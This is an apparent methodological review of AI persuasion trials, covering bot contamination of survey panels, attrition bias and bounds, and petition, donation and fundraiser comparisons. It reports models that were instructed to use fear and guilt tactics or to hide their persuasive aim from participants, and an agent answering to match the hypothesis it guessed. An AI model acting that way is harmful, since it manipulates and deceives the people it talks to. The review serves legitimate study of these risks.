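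Prolific has an interest in reporting a low number, but the two studies also measured different things. Prolific's tool detects signs of an automated browser, so it doesn't flag a person who pastes in text. The five tests that Zhang and colleagues used are more likely to flag that person. Both studies found far higher rates on Mechanical Turk than anywhere else, but this matters less for future trials because the platform stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

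On the better panels, human participants who submit AI-written responses seem to be more common than AI agents. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyses keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% pasted text or pressed too few keys to have typed their answer, even though the studies had tried to deter this. That is well below the 34% who told Zhang, Xu and Alvero they had used AI for open-ended answers, but people who have used AI in some surveys may not use it in every one.

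### How bots change an estimated effect

Suppose that 10% of participants are bots that ignore the message, and that the message raises signing by 4 points among people. Random assignment puts about the same share of bots in each arm, and their answers do not depend on the arm. The expected difference between the arms is then

0.90 × 4 + 0.10 × 0 = 3.6 points.

The sample size a study needs is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the effect size. If the effect shrinks by 10%, the study therefore needs about 23% more participants (1/0.90² ≈ 1.23).

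| Share of bots that ignore the message | A 4-point effect becomes | Increase in required sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9 points | 4% |
| 6% | 3.8 points | 13% |
| 10% | 3.6 points | 23% |
| 20% | 3.2 points | 56% |
| 41% | 2.4 points | 187% |

These increases in required sample assume that answers vary as much with the bots as without them. If the message raises signing among people from 15% to 19%, and bots click at random so that half of them sign, answers vary more and the 23% increase becomes 42%. If the bots never sign, the increase is only 13%. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* reports similar figures from simulations of outsourced answers. When 9% of participants cheat, the effect size falls by 10% and the required sample grows by up to 30%.

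A bot that ignores the message, like a person who scrolls past it, can shrink an effect but can't create or reverse one. An AI agent reads the message, so its answers can push the estimate in either direction. Suppose the message moves people by 4 points, and 10% of responses come from AI agents whose answers move by r points. The expected estimate is then 0.90 × 4 + 0.10 × r. It stays at 4 if agents react like people, rises to 6 if they move by 24 points, and falls to 2.6 if they move 10 points the other way. A larger sample doesn't remove this error.

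Westwood found a large reaction of this kind when repeating an experiment on whether Americans are less willing to attack a country if it is a democracy. In an earlier study, 50% of human participants supported a strike on a non-democracy and 41% supported one on a democracy, a difference of 9 percentage points. The agent's figures were 57% and 23%, a difference of 34 points. If such agents made up 10% of a sample, the measured effect would be about 11.5 points instead of 9.

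When Westwood asked the agent what the study was about, it identified the hypothesis in more than 84% of trials, so its answers may have followed what the researchers seemed to expect. The purpose of a persuasive appeal is usually even easier to guess. But the error that agents introduce varies a good deal from study to study. In a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the effect was only 3 points larger for the agent than for humans, so a sample with 10% agents would have overstated the human effect by 0.3 points.

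Agents could also make a persuasive message look weaker. Many trials measure opinion before and after a conversation, and an agent that keeps its answers consistent might repeat its first rating. A model's training can also rule out some answers. Westwood's agent never endorsed two items on a questionnaire about wanting chaos, whatever identity it had. If a trial's outcome were agreement with a position that the model's training discourages, no message could change such an agent's answer.

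Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how suspected agents influence results by asking participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Participants who failed a test rated it 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. But people who use AI in surveys are also likely to think it acceptable, so the gap may reflect their own views rather than answers generated by software. The average answer to a question can also shift a great deal without changing the difference between two experimental arms.

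### False positives

A bot filter can be useful on a badly contaminated platform but mostly harmful on a clean one, because the chance that a flagged participant is a bot depends on how many bots there are. In Gordon's test, the reCAPTCHA score caught 96% of agents and wrongly flagged 7% of people. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 participants were agents, it would flag about 10 agents and 69 people, so nearly nine in ten of those removed would be human. If 400 were agents, it would flag 384 agents and 42 people.

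Wrongly removing people, even before assignment, can change which population the result describes. Westwood warns that difficult tests could screen out people with less education and non-native speakers. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect identity checks to exclude people too, because undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry would refuse them.

### A classifier check in a chatbot trial

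Filtering on what people write during the experiment adds the problem of post-treatment selection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) is a recent example. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults from Prolific talked to a persuasive chatbot. They saw no disclosure, a label identifying the chatbot as AI, or that label plus the chatbot's instructions to persuade them.

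After the trial, the researchers ran a text classifier, Pangram 4, on each participant's chat messages and explanation of their stance. It flagged 92 people (6.1%) for writing at least some of their text with AI. When the researchers classified the two kinds of text separately, it flagged 79 people for their chat messages. The table shows how removing them changed the estimated effects on persuasion, in points out of 100.

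| Participants analysed | Number | AI label compared with no disclosure | Label and instructions compared with no disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,500 | +0.06 | −6.77 |
| Without the 92 flagged for any text | 1,408 | +0.06 | −7.19 |
| Without the 79 flagged for chat messages | 1,421 | −0.18 | −7.19 |

Excluding the 92 flagged participants did not change the conclusions. The larger effect grew slightly, as it would if those participants had ignored the disclosure, since 6.77 divided by the 93.9% of participants who remain is 7.21. But this is weak evidence that they ignored it. If the 92 were spread evenly over the three groups, an estimate of the effect among them would have a standard error of about 5 points, so they could also have reacted like everyone else.

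The classifier's reported false-positive rate is 0.0041%, so it would make fewer than one mistake among 1,500 people. That rate may not hold for short, informal chat messages. The share of people flagged rose with the amount they had written, from 0.7% of those with fewer than 50 words to 18.7% of those with more than 200. People who use AI may produce longer texts, or the classifier may miss AI use in short ones, in which case the 6.1% estimate is too low.

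Excluding flagged participants is risky because the flag is related to length, and the disclosure affected how much people wrote. Those who saw the chatbot's instructions sent an average of 3.4 messages, compared with 3.0 in the group without a disclosure. If the disclosure led sceptical people to argue at length and the classifier wrongly flagged some of them, removing them would make that group look easier to persuade than it was. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr avoided this problem by keeping everyone in the main analysis and excluding flagged participants only as a robustness check.

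Excluding suspected AI users carries a greater risk of bias when only one arm has a conversation. Suppose a chatbot has no effect and each arm has 1,000 participants, including 100 who use AI to write. If 20% of the people who write for themselves sign a petition and 5% of the AI users do, each arm has 185 signatures. Participants write more in the chat arm, so a classifier detects 80 of the AI users there but only 20 in the control arm, where participants write a single sentence. After the exclusions, the signing rate is 181 out of 920 (19.7%) in the chat arm and 184 out of 980 (18.8%) in the control arm, so the chatbot appears to raise signing by 0.9 percentage points.

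Researchers also have less reason to remove participants who paste AI-written replies into the chat than to remove bots. These participants may still read the chatbot's answers and hold a real opinion at the end. A campaign that used the chatbot would reach such people too, so an estimate of the chatbot's effect on the public should include them.

A team that wants to filter on writing can collect a sample before assignment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, asked everyone at the start what one thing they would change about the world. A language model graded the answers for coherence and screened out 56 people. This would not stop AI-written answers, because they are usually coherent. But a classifier could examine the same text, and the disclosure could not have influenced it. The classifier rarely flags short texts, so it would also be useful to record typing and pasting on that page.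 *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a set of experiments on AI use by survey participants, finds that copying and pasting are a relatively reliable sign of AI use. It also recommends giving participants explicit instructions about AI and asking whether they used it.

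## Records of dropout in AI persuasion trials

Dropout after assignment can bias a comparison just as exclusions can, and people have more reasons to leave a chatbot conversation than a page of text.

### Why people leave a chatbot conversation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three studies, separate from the petition trials, that tested 19 language models on British adults from Prolific. Participants could collect their fee after two turns, but the persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. In that time, participants can drop out because the software stalls, the model writes nonsense, or they dislike its position.

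The way a survey presents the conversation also affects dropout. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues had chatbots argue with Americans who believed that fraud had changed the result of the 2020 presidential election. When the exchange ran in a chat window, 6.9% to 15.1% of participants left, depending on the chatbot's instructions. When it looked like an ordinary survey, 3.6% to 7.1% left. In a second experiment, 14.9% of participants left a chat about cats and dogs and 14.1% left one about election fraud, so the political topic was probably not the main cause of dropout.

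In the British studies, the models used one of eight persuasion strategies, such as storytelling or presenting facts. Dropout did not differ significantly between the strategies in any study, but it did differ between models. The smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B, lost 10.6% of its participants and persuaded the rest very little, presumably because its replies made little sense.

Longer waits for replies may also contribute to dropout. In the second study, some of the commercial models generated 12 candidate replies at every turn so that another model could choose the most persuasive. Dropout was 4.1% for these models and 2.8% for the versions without this step (p = 0.025). The third study used 20 candidates, and dropout was 3.5% with the step and 3.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

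### How unequal dropout creates false findings

In *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, Zhou and Fishbach (2016) saw 30% to 50% of participants quit standard psychology experiments online. To show the danger of such dropout, they deliberately ran experiments whose results could not be true. Collins, in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, describes one in which people wrote about either eyeliner or aftershave. Those who finished the eyeliner task weighed about 23 pounds less than those who finished the aftershave task.

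Many people had quit when they saw the task. Women made up 43% of those who finished in the eyeliner group but only 30% in the aftershave group. This imbalance explains only part of the result. If men weigh 30 pounds more than women on average, a gap of 13 percentage points accounts for about 4 pounds. The rest must come from other differences between the people who stayed, or from chance.

Another experiment by Zhou and Fishbach gave a more believable false result. They asked 198 people for their position on gun control, had half of them explain it in writing, and asked for it again. Explaining a position seemed to make people more supportive of gun control. But 36% of the writing group had dropped out, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody had dropped out of the other group. The error was easy to find because the first answers showed the positions of the people who dropped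 out.

A demanding task does not always drive out the least careful people. In *Data Replicada #6*, a post on the research methods blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2020) repeated a study in which people described either three occasions when something was scarce or three things they had done last week. More people quit the scarcity task, but 23.4% of those who stayed had ignored the instructions, compared with 11.1% in the other group.

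Joe and Leif attribute the imbalance to honest people giving up when they can't think of three examples, while careless people type "good" and move on. The careless people also gave senseless answers to the later questions, which was enough to produce a significant effect. The coder knew which group each person was in, though most cases were obvious. The original researchers found no such imbalance in their own data. A chatbot that requires thoughtful replies could likewise lead honest people to drop out of its arm while careless people stay.

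Warnings can reduce dropout without making it equal across conditions. Zhou and Fishbach halved dropout by telling people how much damage quitting does and having them type "I will answer open-ended questions". Joe and Leif warned people about a tedious vowel-counting task and had them complete it before being assigned to a condition. Total dropout fell sharply, but many more people still dropped out of the scarcity task than the other task.

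### Dropout in the British studies

Hackenburg and colleagues also required everyone to pass a short writing test before assignment and to explain their opinion on the issue before the conversation. This early writing may be one reason so few people left later. As in the petition trials, the control group usually had a conversation too.

| Part of the research | Left after assignment | Control arm | Arm with the highest dropout | Test for differences between arms |
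|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first conversation | 3.5% | 3.1% | Qwen1.5-0.5B, 10.6% | p < 0.001 |
| Study 1, second conversation | 1.7% | 1.5% | GPT-4o, 1.7% | p = 0.40 |
| Study 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | GPT-4.5, 4.9% | p < 0.001 |
| Study 3 | 3.2% | 2.0% | Grok-3, 4.5% | p < 0.001 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report "some evidence" that dropout differed between conditions, but this understates the evidence, because three p-values were below 0.001. They therefore repeated their analyses, replacing each missing final opinion with the one that person gave before the conversation. All the key results stayed substantively the same.

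This replacement, called imputation from baseline, assumes that people who left had not changed their minds and would not have if they had stayed. If that is right, the effect on everyone is roughly the effect on those who stayed, multiplied by the share who stayed. In the first conversation of study 1, 96.9% of participants stayed, and GPT-4o moved their opinion by 8.43 points out of 100. The product is 8.2, close to the 8.15 from the imputed analysis.

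So few people dropped out that imputation could hardly have changed the result, so the agreement is weak evidence that dropout did not bias the estimate. The assumption also fails if people left because the chatbot annoyed them and hardened their opposition. If the 3.1% who left the GPT-4o arm had each moved 30 points away from its position, the effect would be about 7.2 points. Imputation also counts guesses as data, so the standard error fell slightly, from 0.26 to 0.25, without any new information about the missing people.

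How a trial handles missing answers matters more when more people drop out. Hopkins and colleagues found that a chatbot that responded to people's own reasons for believing in election fraud reduced that belief by 3.6 points more than a chat about cats and dogs did. Imputing the missing answers from baseline reduced the difference to 2.9 points and raised the p-value from 0.013 to 0.037.

### What an attrition test can detect

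Many researchers test whether dropout rates differ between arms and ignore the losses if the difference is not significant. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran such tests in two experiments with Americans from CloudResearch Connect. Before talking to a persuasive chatbot, some participants read a general warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. In the second experiment, a third group was also told which side the chatbot would argue for. Across both experiments, the warnings roughly halved the change in opinion.

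| Experiment | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (housing policy) | 1.2% left | 0.9% left | – |
| 2 (15 political questions) | 7.9% left | 10.3% left | 11.6% left |

None of the differences was significant at the usual threshold, but the one for the specific warning arm came close (p = 0.064), so Orchinik and Rand repeated the combined analysis without that arm. The estimated reduction in persuasion fell from 48.1% to 45.9% (95% confidence interval 33.4% to 58.4%).

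The rerun shows that the combined result does not depend on the specific warning. But the rerun still includes the second experiment's general-warning arm, where more people also dropped out than in the control arm. The p-value for that difference was above 0.20, but this is weak evidence that the general warning had no effect on dropout. With about 450 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −1.4 to 6.2 percentage points. If the warning truly raised dropout from 8% to 11%, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

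In a very large trial, a test comparing dropout between groups can find a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter. The p-value depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the gap, and it contains no information about the opinions of the people who left.

For the same reason, identical dropout rates do not show that the arms lost the same kinds of people. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, opinion averages 50 out of 100 in both arms, and 6% of each arm leaves. The chatbot arm loses opponents, whose opinions average 20, and the control arm loses people who are bored, whose opinions average 50. The chatbot arm now averages (50 − 0.06 × 20) / 0.94, or 51.9, while the control arm still averages 50, so the chatbot appears to have moved opinion by 1.9 points.

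Recording opinions before assignment helps here, because the team could see that the remaining participants already differed and adjust for it. Imputation from baseline would also restore both averages to 50. Neither adjustment nor imputation helps if the people who leave are unusually stubborn. For example, of two opponents who both rate a policy 20, the one who would never change their mind may quit while the one open to argument stays. The starting opinions would then match between the arms, even though the chatbot's arm had lost the people it could not persuade.

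### Worst-case bounds

A team can calculate how much the missing people's answers could change the result without guessing what those answers would have been. Suppose the petition for the national park is on an outside website, and the team asks people at the end of the survey whether they signed it. Each arm has 1,000 people. In the message arm, 940 people answer and 188 of them (20%) signed. In the control arm, 980 answer and 98 (10%) signed. The observed effect is 10 percentage points, but the team doesn't know whether the 60 people missing from the message arm and the 20 missing from the control arm signed.

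The worst case for the message is that none of its 60 missing people signed and all 20 missing people in the control arm did. The best case is the reverse. Both calculations include all 1,000 people in each arm.

| Assumption | Message arm | Control arm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore everyone who left | 188 of 940 (20.0%) | 98 of 980 (10.0%) | 10.0 points |
| Worst case, lowest effect | 188 of 1,000 (18.8%) | 118 of 1,000 (11.8%) | 7.0 points |
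| Worst case, highest effect | 248 of 1,000 (24.8%) | 98 of 1,000 (9.8%) | 15.0 points |
| Lee, lowest effect | 188 of 940 (20.0%) | 98 of 940 (10.4%) | 9.6 points |
| Lee, highest effect | 188 of 940 (20.0%) | 58 of 940 (6.2%) | 13.8 points |

The worst-case bounds are 8 points apart because the dropout rates, 6% and 2%, add up to 8%. The bounds require no assumption about why people left, but they don't include sampling error, which would extend the lower end from 7.0 to about 3.9 points at the 95% confidence level.

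### Lee's trimming bounds

The last two rows use a method published by the economist David Lee in 2009, which estimates the effect only for people who would answer in either arm. *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments* (Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate, 2023) calls these people always-reporters. Lee's method assumes that assignment can change whether people respond in one direction only. Here that means the appeal may cause some people to drop out, but it never keeps anyone who would have dropped out after the neutral text.

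If seeing the appeal never makes someone answer who otherwise wouldn't, the 940 people who answered in the message arm are all always-reporters, meaning they would answer in either arm. The control arm has 40 more, who answered only because they did not see the appeal. The team can't tell which 40 of the 980 these are, so it calculates the effect twice, first removing the 40 that make it smallest and then the 40 that make it largest. Removing 40 people who didn't sign leaves 98 signers among 940 and an effect of 9.6 points. Removing 40 signers instead leaves 58 signers and an effect of 13.8 points.

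The assumption is doubtful for a political chatbot, which may drive away opponents while holding the interest of supporters who would have abandoned a chat about the postal service. In the example, at most 20 people per 1,000 could be such supporters, because only 20 left the control arm. Allowing for all 20 means trimming 20 people from the message arm and 60 from the control arm, which widens the bounds to 7.6 and 16.3 points. Always-reporters can also be an unusual group. Lo and colleagues warn that when many people leave, the effect on those who would always stay is likely to be an extremely misleading answer to the original question.

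### Applying bounds to the published trials

The same worst-case arithmetic works for opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first conversation with GPT-4o, 3.1% of participants dropped out of each arm, message and control. Giving every missing person the most extreme opinion puts the effect between about 5.1 and 11.3 points, so dropout cannot explain the finding that GPT-4o persuades people. Qwen1.5-0.5B had an effect of 1.2 points and dropout of 10.6%, so even the sign of its effect is uncertain.

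Dropout can change comparisons between good models more easily than comparisons with the control group, because the differences are smaller. In study 3, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4.5 by 1.3 points, while about 3% of participants dropped out of one arm and 4% out of the other. If those people had given extreme answers, the order could have reversed. Such answers are improbable, but ranking models by persuasiveness requires assumptions about dropout that aren't needed to establish the overall effect.

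In the first warning experiment, the general warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. So few people dropped out that extreme answers from them could shift this estimate by at most 1.2 points, leaving a reduction of at least 0.6 before sampling error. In the second experiment, the warnings reduced persuasion by 3.2 and 3.5 points, but extreme answers from dropouts could shift these estimates by 8 points or more. The first experiment's result is therefore much less vulnerable to selective dropout, even though its measured effect is smaller.

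Readers can make these calculations only if researchers publish dropout by arm. Lo and colleagues found that 60% of 131 articles in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* from 2014 to 2021 did not mention attrition. Of the 33 that reported some attrition, three clearly analysed and accounted for it. These gaps arise partly because some survey companies deliver only completed questionnaires, so a team should ask for the unfinished ones before it signs a contract.

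### Losses weeks after the conversation

Far more participants are missing when researchers measure opinions again later. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants one month after study 1. The analysis of the second conversation includes about 19,070 of the 29,048 people originally assigned, so about 34% are missing, compared with 1.7% at the end of the first session. Some of them may never have received an invitation, which would not bias the results if invitations were sent at random.

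Among the people who answered both times, the effect fell from 9.0 points to 3.7, so about 42% of it remained. Because both figures come from the same people, the drop can't be due to a change in who answered. But the figures provide little evidence about the third of participants who did not come back.

With a third of each arm missing, the worst-case bounds would be about 68 points apart, too wide to be useful. The estimate then depends largely on how the missing opinions are imputed. The effect after a month would be about 2.5 points if all the missing participants had returned to their original opinions, and about 5.5 points if they had moved as much as the others at first and kept the opinions they held right after the conversation.

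People also leave for different reasons at different times. Someone who quits mid-conversation may be reacting to the chatbot, whereas someone who misses a survey a month later may be on holiday or have stopped using Prolific. Each person lost at follow-up can therefore cause less bias than each person lost during the session, even when follow-up loses many more people. Teams can check this by offering a random sample of those who did not return more money to answer. Lo and colleagues recommend combining this second attempt with bounds for those who still do not respond.

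## Trials that measure actions instead of opinions

Most of the trials that recorded dropout well measured opinions, and moving a slider on a screen takes almost no effort. Campaigns and charities usually want more than a favourable rating, so several teams now end their experiments by asking participants for a signature, money or some effort.

### Outcomes ranked by cost

| Outcome | Cost to the participant | Resemblance to a real request |
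|---|---|---|
| Saying yes to an anonymous petition or to a talk with an adviser | None | Low, because nothing follows from the answer |
| Choosing which charity gets the researchers' money | One click | Moderate, because the money moves but belongs to someone else |
| Clicking up to 100 times to raise money | A short, dull task | Low, because charities don't raise money this way |
| Signing a real petition with name and email address | Some privacy, and emails from the organisation | High, because campaigns ask for exactly this |
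| Giving up part of a bonus | Between 50 cents and £4 in recent trials | Fairly high, though the participant has only just received the money |

People would disagree about the order of the last three rows, since someone who guards their email address may find it easier to give up 50 cents. An outcome also isn't realistic just because it demands a lot of participants. Signing a petition is less work than clicking 100 times, but it is more realistic because a campaign would use the signature.

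### Demand effects and invented organisations

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and act to produce it. Outcomes that place no burden on participants are the most susceptible. Asking for a signature that leads to campaign emails offers some protection, although a participant eager to please can type a false name or a spare email address.

In their two petition trials, Hackenburg and colleagues told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, but the conversations lasted seven minutes on average, and many participants could probably guess. The trials collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, so about 3,200 responses came from repeat participants, who had already read a debriefing at the end of an earlier session. Random assignment spreads these people across the arms, but it doesn't remove demand effects, because participants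 get hints of what the researchers want to see only in the persuasive conversations.

The second trial provides some evidence that demand effects do not explain the results. The easiest way to please a researcher is to give a higher rating, yet support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, while signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. This evidence is suggestive at best, because participants had already rated the petition once and may have wanted to look consistent, and the chatbot was asking them for a signature, not a rating. Researchers could test for demand effects directly by telling a random part of the sample what result they expect and measuring how much those participants' behaviour changes.

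Inventing the organisation that receives the money creates other problems. In the Google DeepMind evaluation, Akbulut and colleagues made up non-profits such as the Digital Liberties Coalition, and barred participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. This gives every participant the same information and prevents existing loyalties from affecting the result. But cautious people don't give money to a group they have never heard of, so donations may be low in every arm, which leaves the chatbot less room to show an effect. The chatbot also has no real track record to cite. Panel members who learn in the debriefing that the organisation was fictitious may also doubt that the donation in their next study is real, which would make their choice in that study hypothetical.

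### The British petition trials

Hackenburg and colleagues used real petitions from organisations, including Liberty's petition against facial recognition and a Woodland Trust petition to protect trees. Each trial had eight petitions, and the software assigned each participant to one. Participants rated the petition and the organisation, talked to a model, and rated both again. About a fifth were in the control group and talked to the model about a neutral topic such as recycling.

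Everyone then received the same invitation to sign the petition with a name and email address, and only completed signatures counted. These details went to the petition's website, and the researchers did not store them.

| | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 8,412 | 10,317 |
| Left after assignment | 339 (4.0%) | 301 (2.9%) |
| Failed an attention check | 73 | 66 |
| Analysed | 8,000 | 9,950 |
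| Effect on signing the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Effect on choosing the petition's organisation over another charity | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Effect on the share of the bonus donated | +4.9 points | – |
| Effect on clicks in the effort task | +2.3 clicks | – |

The losses are too small to explain the gains in signing. If they were spread evenly across the arms, the gains would still be at least about 7 and 15 points in the worst case, before accounting for sampling error.

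The effects on money and effort are much smaller. Participants in the first trial could donate any part of a bonus of 50p to £4, and the conversation raised the average donation by 8p. In the effort task, each click raised 3p for the organisation, so the 2.3 extra clicks were worth about 7p. The effort result was no longer significant when one petition, against child poverty, was excluded.

One likely reason for the gap is that the models were instructed to get a signature, not to change the other outcomes. Both groups rated the petition and received the survey's invitation to sign, but only one group had spent several minutes with a chatbot urging them to sign. The 12.8 and 19.7 points therefore combine the effect of the model's arguments with the effect of a personal request. A third group that received a short written request to sign would have helped separate these effects.

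The larger gain in the second trial does not show that newer models are more persuasive, because the team also changed most of the prompts and two of the eight petitions. Both trials used a prompt that told models to supply facts about the issue. The gain with that prompt was about 12 points in the first trial and 16 in the second, so the new prompts can't account for the whole increase.

### Whether opinion effects predict signatures

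In both trials, the conversations changed opinions as well as actions, compared with the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the conversations that changed opinions most produced the most signatures. They compared 15 conditions in the first trial (five models, each with three kinds of persuasive prompt) and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The correlation between the effect on petition support and the effect on signing was 0.05 in the first trial (p = 0.85) and 0.18 in the second (p = 0.68).

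These correlations are across conditions, so they do not show that people who change their minds fail to act. They are also imprecise because there are so few conditions. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55 for 15 conditions and from −0.60 to 0.79 for eight. Pooling the two gives a correlation of about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. A near-perfect correlation looks unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible.

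Sampling error also pulls such correlations towards zero. The first trial had only about 430 people in each of the 15 conditions, so the standard error of each signing rate was around 2.3 points. If the true gains in signing varied between conditions with a standard deviation of 1 point, even a perfect correlation with opinion would show up as about 0.4. Noise is less of a problem in the second trial, which had about 1,000 people per strategy and found statistically significant differences in signing (p = 0.002), but a correlation based on only eight points is still imprecise.

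The comparison between prompts is more convincing because it uses random assignment directly. In the first trial, the prompt to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen prompts. But signing rose by 12 points with the facts prompt and 13 points with the randomly chosen ones. In the second trial, the same approach was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures.

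| Strategy in the second trial | Gain in signing |
|---|---|
| A prompt that let the model choose among all the strategies | 23.7 points |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Moving from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 points |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 points |

A team that chose its strategy by testing opinions could thus have picked the one that produced the fewest signatures. Concluding that some strategies do nothing would have been a worse mistake. All eight strategies raised signing by at least 16 points, although their effects on petition support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations and some were too small to distinguish from zero.

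How much people felt they had learned fits the same pattern. Across the 15 conditions, it correlated at 0.87 (approximate interval 0.65 to 0.96) with the effect on petition support and at −0.15 (−0.61 to 0.39) with the effect on signing. The intervals do not overlap, although noise in the signing rates would by itself weaken the second correlation.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the conversations affected supporters and non-supporters of the petition differently. In exploratory analyses, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and signing increased mainly among those who already had. Participants had rated the petition before the conversation, so this split is sound. A supporter who has not signed has little opinion left to change but can still be persuaded to sign. The team checked whether supporters' ratings were already too close to the top of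 the seven-point scale to rise much, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation evaluation

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a policy, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. In one arm, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it the same hidden goal but instructed it not to deceive or invent facts. The control group read cards that also favoured one side.

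At the end of each study, participants could make a free commitment and one that involved money. The table gives the share who made each one, with the three countries combined.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Slanted cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: willing to sign a petition | 40.3% | 38.8% | 33.6% |
| Policy: donated from the bonus | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 19.7% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
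| Finance: staked a bonus on their own investment plan | 62.3% | 59.9% | 52.1% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 21.4% | 21.1% | 20.4% |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a supplement trial | 11.0% | 9.9% | 9.7% |

The AI arms differed significantly from the cards only on the petition and the investment stake. The donation result does not rule out a difference. The gap between the first AI arm and the cards was 2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 5.3.

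Akbulut and colleagues included all 3,603 people from the policy studies in the petition analysis, since the denominators in the appendix (1,193, 1,192 and 1,218) add up to that total. Each petition matched the opinion that the participant gave after the conversation, so someone who finished on the other side counts as not having signed the model's petition. Analysing only those who ended up on the model's side would have selected participants on a post-treatment variable. Including everyone avoids this problem and makes the comparison between arms sound, although the outcome still combines opinion with willingness to sign.

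We can roughly estimate how much changed opinions and readiness to act each contributed. In the arm with only a goal, 684 people started out neutral or on the model's side, and 232 others changed sides. If none of the 684 moved away, 77% of that arm finished on the model's side. The same calculation gives 69% for the arm with cards. In each arm, about half of these people signed (50% and 49%), so most of the 5-point gain could come from changed opinions, with little or no change in readiness to act on them. This breakdown is only descriptive, because people who had just changed sides may have been less willing to sign, and the model may have offset that by making others more willing.

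The investment stake has a different weakness because participants staked up to £1, $1 or the rupee equivalent on their own final plan, which could mix the two funds in any proportion. A higher rate of staking may mean that talking to the model made people more confident in their plan or more willing to gamble, regardless of which fund it had recommended.

In health, the slanted cards persuaded 46% of the people who started on the other side, and the model given only a goal persuaded 41%. The cards persuaded 31% in policy and 35% in finance, so the small differences in the health rows may reflect unusually persuasive cards rather than an ineffective chatbot.

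People in India were more likely than people in the other two countries to make both commitments on policy and health. But these comparisons combined all three arms, including the one in which people only read cards, so they don't show that the model influenced Indian participants more.

The published counts cover only the 10,101 people in the results, so readers cannot tell how many others left or how many the team excluded. Akbulut and colleagues assigned about a third of participants to each arm, but the finance studies ended with 1,144 and 1,145 people in the AI arms and 1,020 in the control arm. If each person had been equally likely to end up in any arm, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in a hundred times. The control arm may have lost more people, or the software may not have divided participants exactly into thirds. Even if the control arm had lost 125 people and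 all of them would have staked their bonus, the share staking in that arm would have been 57%, still below the share in both AI arms.

Akbulut and colleagues corrected a data filtering error after the first version of the paper. The error affected their analysis of whether particular manipulative tactics were associated with changes in belief and action. The first version found no significant link between tactics and actions. In the corrected version, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with fewer changes in belief and fewer actions on the model's side.

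Neither version can show what the tactics caused, because the model chose them during the conversation and may have turned to fear or guilt when a participant resisted. The randomized comparison is better evidence. Instructions to manipulate raised the share of policy replies containing such tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the petition rate rose by only 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

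### AI against professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with professional fundraisers, who are stronger competition than slanted cards or chats about recycling. The team recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and paid them £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. About 2,900 people from Prolific each had a text conversation with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with a model that discussed a neutral topic. The team did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Afterwards, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

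| Comparison | Difference in share of the bonus donated | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI and control | +17.2 points | 11.3 to 23.1 |
| Canvassers and control | +6.4 points | 0.0 to 12.8 |
| AI and canvassers | +10.8 points | 6.4 to 15.1 |

According to the paper's abstract, the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but 17.2 divided by 6.4 is 2.7. The interval for the canvassers extends down to zero, so the ratio could be almost anything above about one. The difference of 10.8 points, or 11p per person, is more reliable.

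Hackenburg and colleagues also separated the effect on whether people gave from the effect on how much donors gave. The AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 points and the average gift among donors by 12.9 points. The second estimate has the same flaw Coppock found in an earlier charity study. It compares only people who donated, so it may partly reflect differences in who chose to donate. The main result avoids this problem by including people who gave nothing and counting their gifts as zero.

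The team excluded people who left before the conversation began or who failed an engagement test graded by GPT-4. Of those matched with a partner, 3.5% left before the donation, with no significant difference between the arms (p = 0.53). That figure omits anyone who gave up while waiting for a partner. Losses at that stage could have differed between the arms, because a canvasser can hold only a limited number of conversations at once, while a model is always available.

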